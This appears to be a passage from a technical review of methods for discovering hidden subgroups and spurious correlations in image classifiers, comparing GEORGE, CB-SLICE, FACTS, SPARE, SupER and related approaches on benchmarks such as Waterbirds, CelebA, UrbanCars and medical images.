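How clearly groups separate in a task-trained network's embeddings also depends on the network's architecture, not just the dataset. Sohoni and colleagues trained two small networks on the same images and labels from undersampled MNIST and plotted their embeddings of the digits 0 to 4, which share a class. LeNet-5, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters at every position in the image, produced clearly separate clusters for the digits. LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with separate weights for every pixel, showed much less separation. Sohoni and colleagues connect this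 to their theory, in which the network should be able to undo the process that turned hidden features into images. A convolutional network is better suited to that because its filters can still detect a stroke that has moved a few pixels. The comparison was visual and covered only two small networks, so it is weak evidence of how larger architectures would rank.

### A comparison of methods for finding error groups

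*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares GEORGE with several other methods for finding the groups on which a classifier fails. It does not retrain any classifier on the results, so the comparison covers only the search for groups.

Their own method, also called CB-SLICE, needs a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts a list of human-named concepts, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those yes-or-no answers alone. CB-SLICE takes the validation images that the model misclassifies. For each class, it picks the ten concepts that most affect the prediction when their values change. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's scores for those concepts, with extra loss terms that favour clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect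 which images belong to it.

The comparison used four datasets, each with two error groups to find:

- **Waterbirds:** the error groups are the usual two minority groups.
- **CelebA:** the task is to predict sex, and blond men are one of the error groups.
- **MetaShift:** the task is to tell cats from dogs in natural photographs. Most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so the error groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
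- **MNIST-Sum:** each image shows two digits from 0 to 3, and the task is to add them. In 90% of the images showing two 1s, the digits are red, and the dataset has only a tenth of the usual number of images showing two 2s. The error groups are pairs of 1s that aren't red, and pairs of 2s.

The main measure is *Precision@10*. For each discovered cluster, it considers the ten images most likely to belong. For each true error group, it finds the cluster with the most members of that group among its ten images. With m error groups G₁ to G_m and clusters C₁, C₂ and so on,

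$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{\lvert \text{top}_{10}(C_j)\cap G_i\rvert}{10}$$

A second measure, average cluster precision, uses the same matching but counts all the images in the matched cluster. The table lists it after Precision@10. The first three methods were applied to ordinary networks, and CB-SLICE to concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together.

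| Dataset | k-means | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

The k-means result on Waterbirds is no better than chance. The validation set has 3,696 images, including 155 of landbirds on water and 44 of waterbirds on land. With four random clusters, the best match for each group would give a Precision@10 of about 0.07.

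Domino, which clusters a general-purpose embedding together with information about the classifier's errors, had the highest Precision@10 of these three methods on every dataset. But on Waterbirds, only 5% of the images in its matched clusters belonged to the error groups. GEORGE's clusters had three times that share, despite their lower Precision@10. A person would learn a lot from the ten most typical images in a Domino cluster like this, but the cluster would be almost useless for group DRO, which uses every member.

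### Is a missing error signal to blame?

Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means does badly because it groups images only by how similar their embeddings are, without any information about errors. The examples in the previous section show how this can happen.

The other scores fit this explanation less well. Konforti and colleagues describe GEORGE as clustering a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, which also contains no direct information about errors, yet it far outperformed k-means. Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss, does use the errors but scored only 0.05 on Waterbirds and 0.07 on MetaShift. They suggest that high loss alone does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. GEORGE also clusters each class separately. If k-means clustered all the images together, it would have tended to find the classes, even with information about errors.

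The scores for GEORGE don't fairly reflect how it performs in its original setup. On Waterbirds, Sohoni and colleagues used the loss component of a strongly regularized ResNet-50, because this worked much better than a UMAP projection. Konforti and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with a very weak penalty on large weights. They also redrew the validation set to have the same spurious correlation as the training set, so that it wouldn't give away information about the groups. They used silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 20, which gave four for GEORGE on Waterbirds.

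The CelebA task differs as well. In Sohoni and colleagues' version, GEORGE had to find men among blond people. Here the classifier predicts sex, so the method has to find blond people among men, where they make up about 2%. The ordinary network classified 95.6% of the blond men correctly, so there was much less of a failure to find than when the task is hair colour. The second error group is unclear. It is described in the text as women with heavy make-up, but the reported accuracies divide women by lipstick, and the network did worse on the women without lipstick. GEORGE's 0.55 on this task therefore can't be compared with the 0.14 precision it reached on the other.

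CB-SLICE has two advantages over the other methods. First, its concept labels include the spurious attributes. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added four background concepts to the 112 that describe the bird, and for MNIST-Sum they added "red". The classifier has therefore learned from labels for the attribute that GEORGE has to find without them. These labels are not enough on their own, however. HiBug2, which searches combinations of concepts for those with low accuracy, received the true concept labels and scored only 0.25 on Waterbirds.

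CB-SLICE also discards the images that the model gets right before clustering. Going by the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report, the concept bottleneck model made about 95 mistakes on the Waterbirds validation set, of which about 30 were landbirds on water and 16 were waterbirds on land. The two error groups average 24% of these mistakes but only 2.7% of the whole set. Clustering then raised average precision considerably, from 0.24 to 0.76. But the clusters can contain at most a fifth of the landbirds on water and about a third of the waterbirds on land, because the model got the rest right. The clusters are useful for explaining failures but unsuitable as groups for group DRO.

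CB-SLICE found a cluster of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds because it had predicted "medium size" for them. About 94% of birds with that label are waterbirds, and nearly all are when the background is a lake. The model still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone was not enough to cause a mistake. Many failures came from the background and the apparent size together. A method that looks for one cluster per background would group these failures with many images that the model classifies correctly.

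Switching from an ordinary network to a concept bottleneck model raised both of GEORGE's scores on MetaShift but lowered both on the other three datasets. On MetaShift, Precision@10 rose from 0.64 to 0.83 or 0.84, depending on how the concept bottleneck model was trained, and average cluster precision rose from 0.26 to about 0.7. Training a network to predict "indoor" and "outdoor" should separate those images in the embedding, which would help on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, the network must also represent over a hundred features of the birds, and these may hide the background. MetaShift's minority groups are also larger, at about 17% of each class instead of 5%. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

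### Two spurious attributes at once

So far, each class has had one spurious attribute to find, and all other variation has counted as nuisance. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car against an urban background (such as an alley) or a country one (such as a forest road), next to an urban object (such as a fireplug) or a country one (such as a cow). The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other.

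The two classes, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, each class has 4,000 training images, which gives the following numbers:

| Background | Object | Share of class | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Differs | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Differs | 4.75% | 190 |
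| Differs | Differs | 0.25% | 10 |

Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups and, at the same strength of correlation, makes the rarest group twenty times rarer. With three such attributes, the expected number of images per class in which all three differ from their usual values is only half an image, so that group may be empty and impossible for any clustering method to find.

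Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 28.4% for ERM, 35.2% for GEORGE, 76.9% for SPARE, and 75.2% for group DRO, which was given the true groups. GEORGE's average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, was 97.9%, so GEORGE hardly changed what the first network had learned.

Worst-group accuracy here mostly reflects accuracy on the rarest group and doesn't show which attribute the classifier relies on. Li, Evtimov and colleagues therefore measure how far accuracy falls below the weighted average when only the background doesn't match the car, when only the object doesn't, and when neither does. Yang and colleagues report these gaps, in percentage points, for SPARE, Just Train Twice and EIIL, a method by Creager and colleagues. EIIL splits the data so that the relation between the first network's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible across the parts,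 then applies group DRO. The epoch is when each method inferred its groups.

| Method | Epoch | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE | 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

When EIIL inferred its groups after one epoch, the classifier performed well with an unusual background and badly with an unusual object. When it inferred them after two epochs, the result was reversed. Just Train Twice shows the same reversal. This is the dilemma in the title of Li, Evtimov and colleagues' paper, where suppressing one shortcut strengthens the other.

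To see why, suppose a method divides each class perfectly by background and then draws equally from the two clusters. The background then matches the car half the time, so it no longer helps to predict the class. The object still matches the car in 95% of the images in each cluster. Of the 200 images per class with an unusual background, 190 have the usual object, so giving them extra weight favors a network that relies on the object instead. Clustering perfectly by one attribute therefore doesn't protect against the other. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about competing methods, which find too small a minority group, have to weight it heavily, and so amplify whatever weaker correlation it contains.

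SPARE might avoid this because, according to its theory, the two attributes make separate contributions to the network's output early in training, and these add up. Suppose each attribute contributes +1 when it matches the class and −1 when it doesn't. Images then get +2 if both match, 0 if one matches and −2 if neither does. Clustering the output would find three clusters instead of four, because images with only an unusual background get the same output as images with only an unusual object. But if training draws equally from the three clusters, the background matches the class in all images from the first, half from the second and none from the third, which averages to one half. The same holds for the object, so both correlations disappear even though the clusters don't match the true groups.

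This cancellation depends on the two attributes having about equal influence and on the ten rarest images of each class making up a third of the training draws. If the background had much more influence than the object, k-means might divide the class by background alone, and the problem would return. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that SPARE came close to the favourable case on UrbanCars, but that is only one dataset, and its two equally strong correlations make it an easy test.

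The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues say they calculate worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by adding the largest gap, a negative number, to the average accuracy. This matches the figures they report for Just Train Twice (95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8) and EIIL. But SPARE's average accuracy of 96.6% and gap of −8.9 would give 87.7%, not the reported 76.9%. SPARE leads the methods that infer groups on either figure, but its lead is uncertain by about 11 points. The test set has only 500 images, about 125 of which have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

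Natural data can also contain multiple shortcuts. In ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that models use it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Researchers had already shown that ImageNet models also rely on backgrounds and textures, so anyone clustering the cartons would have to deal with at least three cues, without knowing how many to look for.

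### Tests on medical images

Experiments on the ISIC skin-lesion dataset show that finding the right clusters may not be enough. Sohoni and colleagues trained a classifier to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. GEORGE separated the benign images with a coloured patch from those without one almost perfectly. In 70% of runs, it also split the images without a patch, a division the researchers had not specified. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters.

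These clusters corresponded to a real difference in performance. The classifier's *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, was 0.957 over all the benign images, 0.922 over those without a patch and 0.875 over those that had needed a biopsy. Retraining on the clusters did not help (0.912 and 0.876 on the last two groups). Group DRO with the true patch labels did not help either (0.923 and 0.875), and barely reduced even the training loss on the images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these lesions may be inherently hard to classify. The clusters are still useful, because a hospital that set its decision threshold from the overall figures would miss more cancers than it expected among the difficult cases.

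Results from newer studies of chest x-rays are less clear-cut. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares automatically discovered groups with what doctors record about the images. The groups mostly reflected how the x-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side. Sex had only a mild influence, on a third of the groups. Clustering by the largest visible differences would be expected to produce this result, so a weaker attribute such as sex could affect the classifier without forming its own cluster.

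The same study found groups that were similar on all the recorded characteristics but differed considerably in performance. One pair differed by 24 percentage points in *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the classifier detects. Something in the images that no recorded attribute accounts for made one group harder to classify than the other. The two worst groups stood out mainly because the classifier's scores for them were systematically high, which makes the groups easy to find but does little to explain why the classifier performs poorly on them.

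Rahman and Ogbuokiri (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Subgroups*, report a more positive result on CheXpert, a large collection of chest x-rays. They embedded the images with CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and their captions, and linked similar embeddings in a graph. They then divided the graph by *spectral clustering*, which separates parts with few links between them and so can keep together irregularly shaped groups that k-means would split. The groups were stable, and performance differed between them in ways that an audit by demographic labels had missed. However, stability is a weak test of whether the groups matter, because a division into front and side views would be stable too.

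As a compromise between general-purpose and task-trained features, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) fits a Gaussian mixture to external embeddings and the classifier's predictions together, with an adjustable weight on the predictions. The rationale, which is consistent with the mixed results with BiT, is that the predictions contain the information that matters for the task, and the external embeddings can include artifacts that don't show up in the classifier's outputs.

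Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, compare clustering with their method, CAPRA, on photographs of the retina and skin lesions, and on chest x-rays. CAPRA predicts named attributes such as age and image quality from each image, using a small set of images with known attributes to correct the predictions. Its groups matched known sources of failure more closely than the clusters did. The comparison favors CAPRA, because it is given the attributes to look for and some labels for them.

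Even with named attributes, Li, Li and colleagues avoid forming every combination, because the number of images per group shrinks too fast. Their retina dataset has seven attributes to check. If each had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, many with hardly any images, but only 14 groups with each attribute taken separately. However, averaging over these larger groups can hide a failure confined to one combination, such as the cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object.

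Better-matched groups did not reliably improve later training. Adding CAPRA's groups to Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2% on the retina photographs and from 27.6% to 41.0% on skin lesions. But adding them to a method that retrains only a network's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy on chest x-rays from 77.7% to 74.5%.

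## Can training be changed so that the groups separate?

If the groups are mixed together in a classifier's embedding, one can cluster some other description of the images or train the network differently. Training an ordinary bird classifier doesn't reward it for separating waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, but a network that relies heavily on the background will treat them very differently. GEORGE used this effect on Waterbirds by strongly regularizing its first network, and SPARE uses it by reading the network's outputs early in training. Several later methods rely mainly on this effect. They don't need the groups to form clusters in an ordinary embedding, but each depends on some other assumption.

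### Amplifying the shortcut before clustering

Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, in *FACTS* (2023), first train a network to depend on the shortcut as much as possible, then look for groups in its outputs. (The name stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice".) The first step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_W(x), y)\big] + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

where h_W is the network with weights W, ℓ is the usual loss, and the average counts every class equally. As in GEORGE's first network, the large penalty λ makes the network rely on the simplest rule available, such as the background.

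The more original part of FACTS is how it chooses λ without group labels. For each candidate value, Yenamandra and colleagues take the checkpoint with the highest training accuracy and calculate, within each class, the variance of the probability it gives to the correct class of each image. They keep the λ with the highest variance averaged across classes, reasoning that a high variance means the network has separated the images within a class.

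The test used NICO++, a collection of photographs with six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting. In the hardest version, 95% of the training images with a given context belong to a single class. The variance was 0.023 at λ = 1, about twice its value at λ = 0.1 or λ = 2. At the chosen setting, training accuracy was 23 percentage points higher on the majority groups than on the minority groups. With ordinary training the difference was 0.1 points, because the network had fit both kinds of group.

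The second step fits a separate Gaussian mixture to the validation images of each class. It describes image i by the amplified network's outputs b_i and by its CLIP embedding z_i, and maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{36} p_j \; p(z_i \mid j)\; p(b_i \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

where p_j is the share of cluster j. The outputs bring together images that the shortcut affects in the same way. The CLIP term keeps each cluster semantically coherent, so that birds on water and birds at sunset can form two clusters even if the network gets both wrong. The exponent α sets the balance between the two terms.

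Using 36 clusters per class leaves room for several minority groups. A class with no minority group needs no special treatment, because FACTS ranks the clusters by accuracy and a person can ignore the accurate ones. In NICO++, where birds usually appear on grass, the two least accurate bird clusters showed birds on water (21% accuracy) and at sunset (22%), while a cluster of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

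The table gives Precision@10 for FACTS, Domino, and Failure Directions, a method by Jain and colleagues that looks for a single direction of failure in each class.

| Dataset | Minority groups | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 30 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 30 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
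| NICO++, 95% correlation | 30 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The Waterbirds scores mean little because Yenamandra and colleagues measured them on the test set, where half of each kind of bird has the unusual background. Even ten random birds of the right class would score about 0.5. Domino scored only 0.53 when Konforti and colleagues kept the training correlation in their evaluation data. CelebA is a fairer test, since men are only about 7% of the blond test faces, but FACTS only ties with Domino there.

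FACTS has a clear advantage over Domino on NICO++, though its clusters are still far from complete. If one takes as many top-ranked images from the best-matching cluster as the true group has members, on average 34% of them belong to the group, compared with 15% for Domino. Clusters of this quality can show a person what is going wrong, but they would make rough group labels for group DRO.

Yenamandra and colleagues measured how much amplification helps to find minority images. They ranked the NICO++ training images by the probability the network gave to the correct class, lowest first, and computed *average precision*, which is high when minority images come first. Random order scored 0.06, an ordinary network 0.14 and the amplified one 0.31. Three other ways of amplifying the shortcut scored between 0.13 and 0.25.

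In an ablation of the clustering step, the amplified network's outputs alone gave a Precision@10 of 0.58, CLIP embeddings alone gave 0.38, and both together gave 0.62. When FACTS kept the CLIP embeddings but used only the predicted class instead of the full outputs, as Domino does, it scored 0.38. The full outputs therefore explain much of its lead over Domino. The CLIP embeddings add little to the score, although they probably make the clusters easier to name.

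### When the shortcut is not the easiest thing to learn

Yenamandra and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is easier to learn than the class, and FACTS relies on this assumption instead of cluster-separability. If the core feature is easier, a heavy penalty pushes the network toward it. Majority and minority images then get similar outputs, so amplification moves the groups closer together. A network trained with a lighter penalty might still use the harder attribute as additional evidence, and the amplified network would not show that bias.

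The rule for choosing λ gives no warning of this, because it rewards any large division within a class. When a share π of the class gets a correct-class probability lower than the rest by an amount g, the variance is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,g^2$$

Perfectly separating a minority group that makes up 5% of the class (g = 1) gives a variance of 0.0475. If 30% of the photographs are dark and the network is 50 percentage points less confident about them, the variance is 0.0525, so the rule would select the λ that separates dark photographs from bright ones.

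FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. With two, as in UrbanCars, a network with limited capacity may rely on only the one that is easier to learn, and the clusters would then leave the other uncorrected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Let Samples Speak* that methods built on assumptions such as the bias being simple can give unsatisfactory results.

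### Using a biased network's predictions as group labels

If a network relies almost entirely on the background, its predictions already identify each bird's background, so clustering is unnecessary. *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025) builds on this idea with a technique called Bias Exploration via Overfitting.

The method first trains a network on a random 10% of the training set, then applies it to the whole set. On Waterbirds, 10% is about 480 images, of which five or six would show a waterbird on land. The network can memorise those few, but it has to classify the other 50 or so in the training set by whatever general rule it has learned. This avoids much of the difficulty that GEORGE faces when a network has fit every training image. Within each class, the method then keeps the half of the images that the network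 classifies most confidently, which should contain few minority images, and trains a new network on only that half. It repeats this selection up to three times.

The technique uses the final network's prediction as the value of the spurious attribute, so a waterbird that the network predicts is a landbird counts as a waterbird on land. With C classes, this gives C² groups, one for each combination of true and predicted class. The 2025 paper describes this as modelling each class as "a mixture of latent groups", but the technique only counts the images in each cell of the table of true and predicted classes and doesn't fit a mixture model. The revised version, *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), renames the technique and describes it in terms of that table.

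Zhao and Zhang report an F1 score of 0.64 for the smallest group on Waterbirds and 0.47 on CelebA. GEORGE's minimum precision and recall for the same groups correspond to F1 scores of about 0.31 and 0.24, so Zhao and Zhang's predicted groups look considerably purer, although the figures come from different papers. Group DRO with their predicted groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA, compared with the 91.4% and 88.9% they cite for the true groups.

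They get better results by sampling the images in a different way. The goal is for the predicted attribute to be distributed identically in every class, so that it no longer helps to predict the class. An image with predicted class i and true class j gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{q_i}{P_{ij}\, M_{ij}}$$

where q_i is the share of all images with prediction i, P_ij is the share of class j with that prediction, and M_ij is the number of images in the cell. The ratio q_i/P_ij would be enough to equalise the distributions. Dividing by M_ij as well goes much further. With the true Waterbirds groups, the formula would draw waterbirds on land 54 times as often as waterbirds on water, so it would reverse the correlation instead of removing it. Zhao and Zhang describe the weighting as deliberately aggressive. It gave worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with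 91.8% and 89.1% when they used the same formula with the true groups.

The technique assumes that each class has its own typical value of the spurious attribute, which isn't true of CelebA. Most blond faces are women, but 51.7% of the faces that aren't blond are women too, so the prediction "not blond" doesn't reliably indicate a man. The share of confident images to keep is also harder to set when the classes differ like this. Keeping 70% instead of 50% raised the F1 score on Waterbirds from 0.64 to 0.67 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.47 to 0.40. The best share depends on how common the majority groups are, which is unknown without group labels. The technique would also fail on a background that isn't typical of any class, such as snow in a dataset where birds usually appear on land or water, because no predicted class would represent it.

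The technique can still work fairly well with two shortcuts at once. UrbanCars has eight groups but only two classes, so the technique can form only four cells. Even so, when both the background and the object were unusual, accuracy was only 4.9 points below the average, compared with 69.2 points for ERM. To keep this gap small, it seems enough for the cells to separate images where the shortcuts mislead the model from images where they help it.

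### Routing examples by whether the network gets them right

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, make the division into groups part of the classifier, which they call a *neural classification tree*. They first train an ordinary classifier for one to three epochs. They then split each class into an "easy" node, for the training images that this classifier got right, and a "hard" node, for those it got wrong. In the next round, the network learns to predict the node instead of the class, with a separate output layer (a *head*) for each node. A new image gets the class of the node with the highest output.

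The procedure can then split every node again by the same rule. In binary form, the update is

$$\text{new node} = 2 \times \text{old node} + d$$

where d is 0 if the network predicted the old node correctly and 1 if it didn't. Garg and colleagues use at most three rounds, and choose the number by the accuracy on the worst of the groups that the tree has predicted.

The estimated group becomes part of the task, so training pushes the embeddings of waterbirds on land away from those of waterbirds on water. The pretrained layers have to change for this to work. When Garg and colleagues froze them and trained only the heads, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 42.3%, compared with 88.0% for the full method.

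Their theory assumes that the first classifier predicts the spurious attribute in place of the class, with a small exception rate ε. The earlier formula for a minority group's share of the errors then applies, with an error rate of ε on the majority groups and 1 − ε on the minority groups. If 95% of the images belong to the majority groups, the minority share of the errors is 72% with ε = 0.02 but only 32% with ε = 0.1.

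Garg and colleagues report recall, the share of each minority group that ended up in the hard node, measured on test images after the second round. They do not report precision, which is how pure the nodes were. One can estimate it by applying their rates to the training set and assuming that every majority image missing from the easy node is in the hard node of the same class. This estimate ignores images from other classes.

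| Minority group | Share of its class | Recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 5.0% | 82% | 36% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5.0% | 74% | 27% |
| Blond men | 5.7% | 73% | 15% |
| Digit 8 in undersampled MNIST | 1.2% | 71% | 6% |
| Unusual colours in Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 84% | 24% |

The hard nodes therefore have a much higher share of minority images than the classes as a whole, but most of their images still come from the majority groups. For blond men, the tree is no purer than GEORGE's clusters and has lower recall. GEORGE's clusters were much purer for the digit 8.

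The worst-group accuracies are mixed. Garg and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from earlier papers:

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Tree | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Undersampled MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 76.4% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

The tree does far better than GEORGE on CelebA, even though its groups are about as impure as GEORGE's. Much of its advantage probably comes from the later training, which draws the same number of CelebA images from every node. On the ISIC skin lesions, the tree's overall AUROC was 0.959 and ERM's was 0.957, which fits Sohoni and colleagues' view that the difficult lesions are inherently hard to classify.

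The minority group in undersampled MNIST, the digit 8, is not especially hard to learn. The first classifier already gets many 8s right and sends them to the easy node, and the final tree does no better than ERM. GEORGE can still find the 8s because their shape sets them apart in the embedding. A method that uses only correctness will miss rare examples that are easy to classify, even if they form a separate cluster.

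The opposite error is also possible, since a hard node contains unclear pictures as well as pictures with unusual backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi argue that common difficulty scores depend largely on spurious features and so are poor measures of the core feature's difficulty. They score the two kinds of difficulty separately and use the scores to choose a training subset. An ordinary classifier trained on the selected images outperformed leading debiasing methods with as little as 10% of the original data.

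Garg and colleagues also argue that separate heads can achieve lower error on the worse group than any single classifier. Their example has a core feature centred at ±1 and a spurious feature centred at ±2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single linear classifier has an error rate of at least 15.9% on its worse group. Using a specialist for each group can reduce this to 1.3%, because in the minority groups the spurious feature reliably indicates the opposite class.

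But a specialist helps only if one knows which group an image belongs to, and the tree must infer the group from the same two features. If the four groups are equally common, the spurious feature carries no information about the class, so the average error of any classifier is at least 15.9%. The worst group's error is at least as high as the average, so the claimed advantage disappears. The tree's good results on Waterbirds and CelebA need some other explanation, such as better balancing or better features.

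### Naming the kind of thing to look at

All of these methods need some minority examples in the training set. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, there would be no hard images to route and no unusual ones to cluster. The data also wouldn't show whether the task was to classify birds or backgrounds, because the labels would be the same either way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, point out that the word "bird" is enough to resolve this ambiguity. They call the broader category that contains all the classes the *superclass*, and their method, SupER, uses it in place of group labels.

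SupER compresses each image into a list of numbers with a β-VAE, a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs while a penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently. The list has two parts, one for features relevant to the superclass and one for everything else, and each part has its own classifier. To tell the parts apart, SupER uses CLIP to make a map A of the pixels that matter for the text "a bird". It then adds the loss

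$$\lVert A - A_{\text{rel}} \rVert^2 + \lVert (1 - A) - A_{\text{irr}} \rVert^2$$

where A_rel and A_irr are the corresponding maps for the two classifiers. The first classifier has to use the pixels that show the bird, and the second has to use the rest. At test time, SupER discards the second classifier.

SupER never divides the images into groups, so it can't identify which images the original classifier fails on. But its worst-group accuracies are strong where the training data are least informative. The table includes a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation and two sets of dog images, Spawrious and SpuCo Dogs. It also includes group DRO with access to whatever groups exist in training.

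| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% correlation | 64.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds, 100% correlation | 46.4% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| Spawrious, average of six versions | 64.9% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 50.7% | 49.9% | 79.9% |
| SpuCo Dogs, about 95% correlation | 54.5% | 83.8% | 69.7% |

In the hardest version of Spawrious, several classes share several spurious attributes, and the test set contains combinations that never occur in training. Balancing the training groups can't help with those combinations. On SpuCo Dogs, where the correlation isn't perfect, the true group labels help much more than the superclass.

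Liu and colleagues also trained and tested a network on birds with the background removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on the usual Waterbirds and 83.0% on the version with a perfect correlation. SupER comes within about three points of the 83.0%. Several other methods exceed the 85.6%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that researchers may have overfitted their methods to the benchmark.

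SupER assumes that the core feature belongs to an object CLIP can locate and that the shortcut lies elsewhere in the image. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the superclass is worded. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the usual Waterbirds and by 44.8 points on the version with a perfect correlation, which would leave SupER below ERM on both. Using "waterfowl" and "songbird", which are too narrow, lowered it by less than three points. Liu and colleagues suggest asking a language model for the superclass. This produced the correct term, "bird", for Waterbirds, but it produced "animal" for the cats and dogs of MetaShift, which lowered accuracy by up to 8.3 points compared with "dog or cat".

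*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also separates each image into parts, but uses them to get group labels. A diffusion model (a kind of image generator) breaks the image into concepts, and the method infers likely values of the spurious attribute from those concepts. Group DRO then uses these values in training.

The limits of a superclass are clearer with faces than with birds, because hair colour and gender both belong to the superclass "human". Directing the network's attention to the person removes neither. Liu and colleagues tested a dataset of faces in which 99.5% of the women are young and 99.5% of the men are old, with gender as the class. On the young men and old women, SupER got 62.8% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for ERM and 62.2% for Just Train Twice. On CelebA, they report SupER only in combination with Just Train Twice. The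 combination raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 83.8%.

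## Can one cluster something other than the model's own features?

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and cluster a different representation of each example, such as an embedding from another network, a map of which pixels influenced the classifier's prediction, or a record of which training examples did. Any of these could separate groups that the classifier's own embedding mixes together.

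Much of this work is called *slice discovery*. A slice is a set of similar examples, and the aim is to find the slices on which a classifier does badly. These slices are not always minority groups, since a classifier can also fail on a rare kind of example, or on a kind that annotators often mislabelled, even without a spurious attribute.

### Embeddings learned from images and text

Domino, a baseline in the tests of FACTS and CB-SLICE, clusters embeddings from a network trained on images paired with text. For photographs, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (*DOMINO*, 2022) used CLIP, which places an image close to text that describes it, so its embeddings tend to capture what people mention about pictures. For chest x-rays and EEG recordings of brain activity, they trained similar networks on the medical data paired with doctors' reports.

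Domino fits one mixture model to the validation examples of all the classes. It maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j \; p(z_i \mid j)\; p(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\; p(\hat y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

where p_j is the share of cluster j, z_i is the embedding of example i, y_i is its true class and ŷ_i is the class that the classifier predicted. The embeddings in each cluster follow a Gaussian distribution. The last two terms are the proportions of the cluster that have those true and predicted classes. A cluster fits well when its members look alike and the classifier treats them alike, for example by mistaking waterbirds for landbirds.

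The exponent γ sets how much weight the classes get relative to the embedding, and Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. Suppose 90% of one cluster has the same predicted class as a given image, but only 10% of a second cluster does. With γ = 1, this difference favours the first cluster as much as if the image lay at the first cluster's centre and 2.1 standard deviations from the second's. With γ = 10, the equivalent distance is 6.6 standard deviations.

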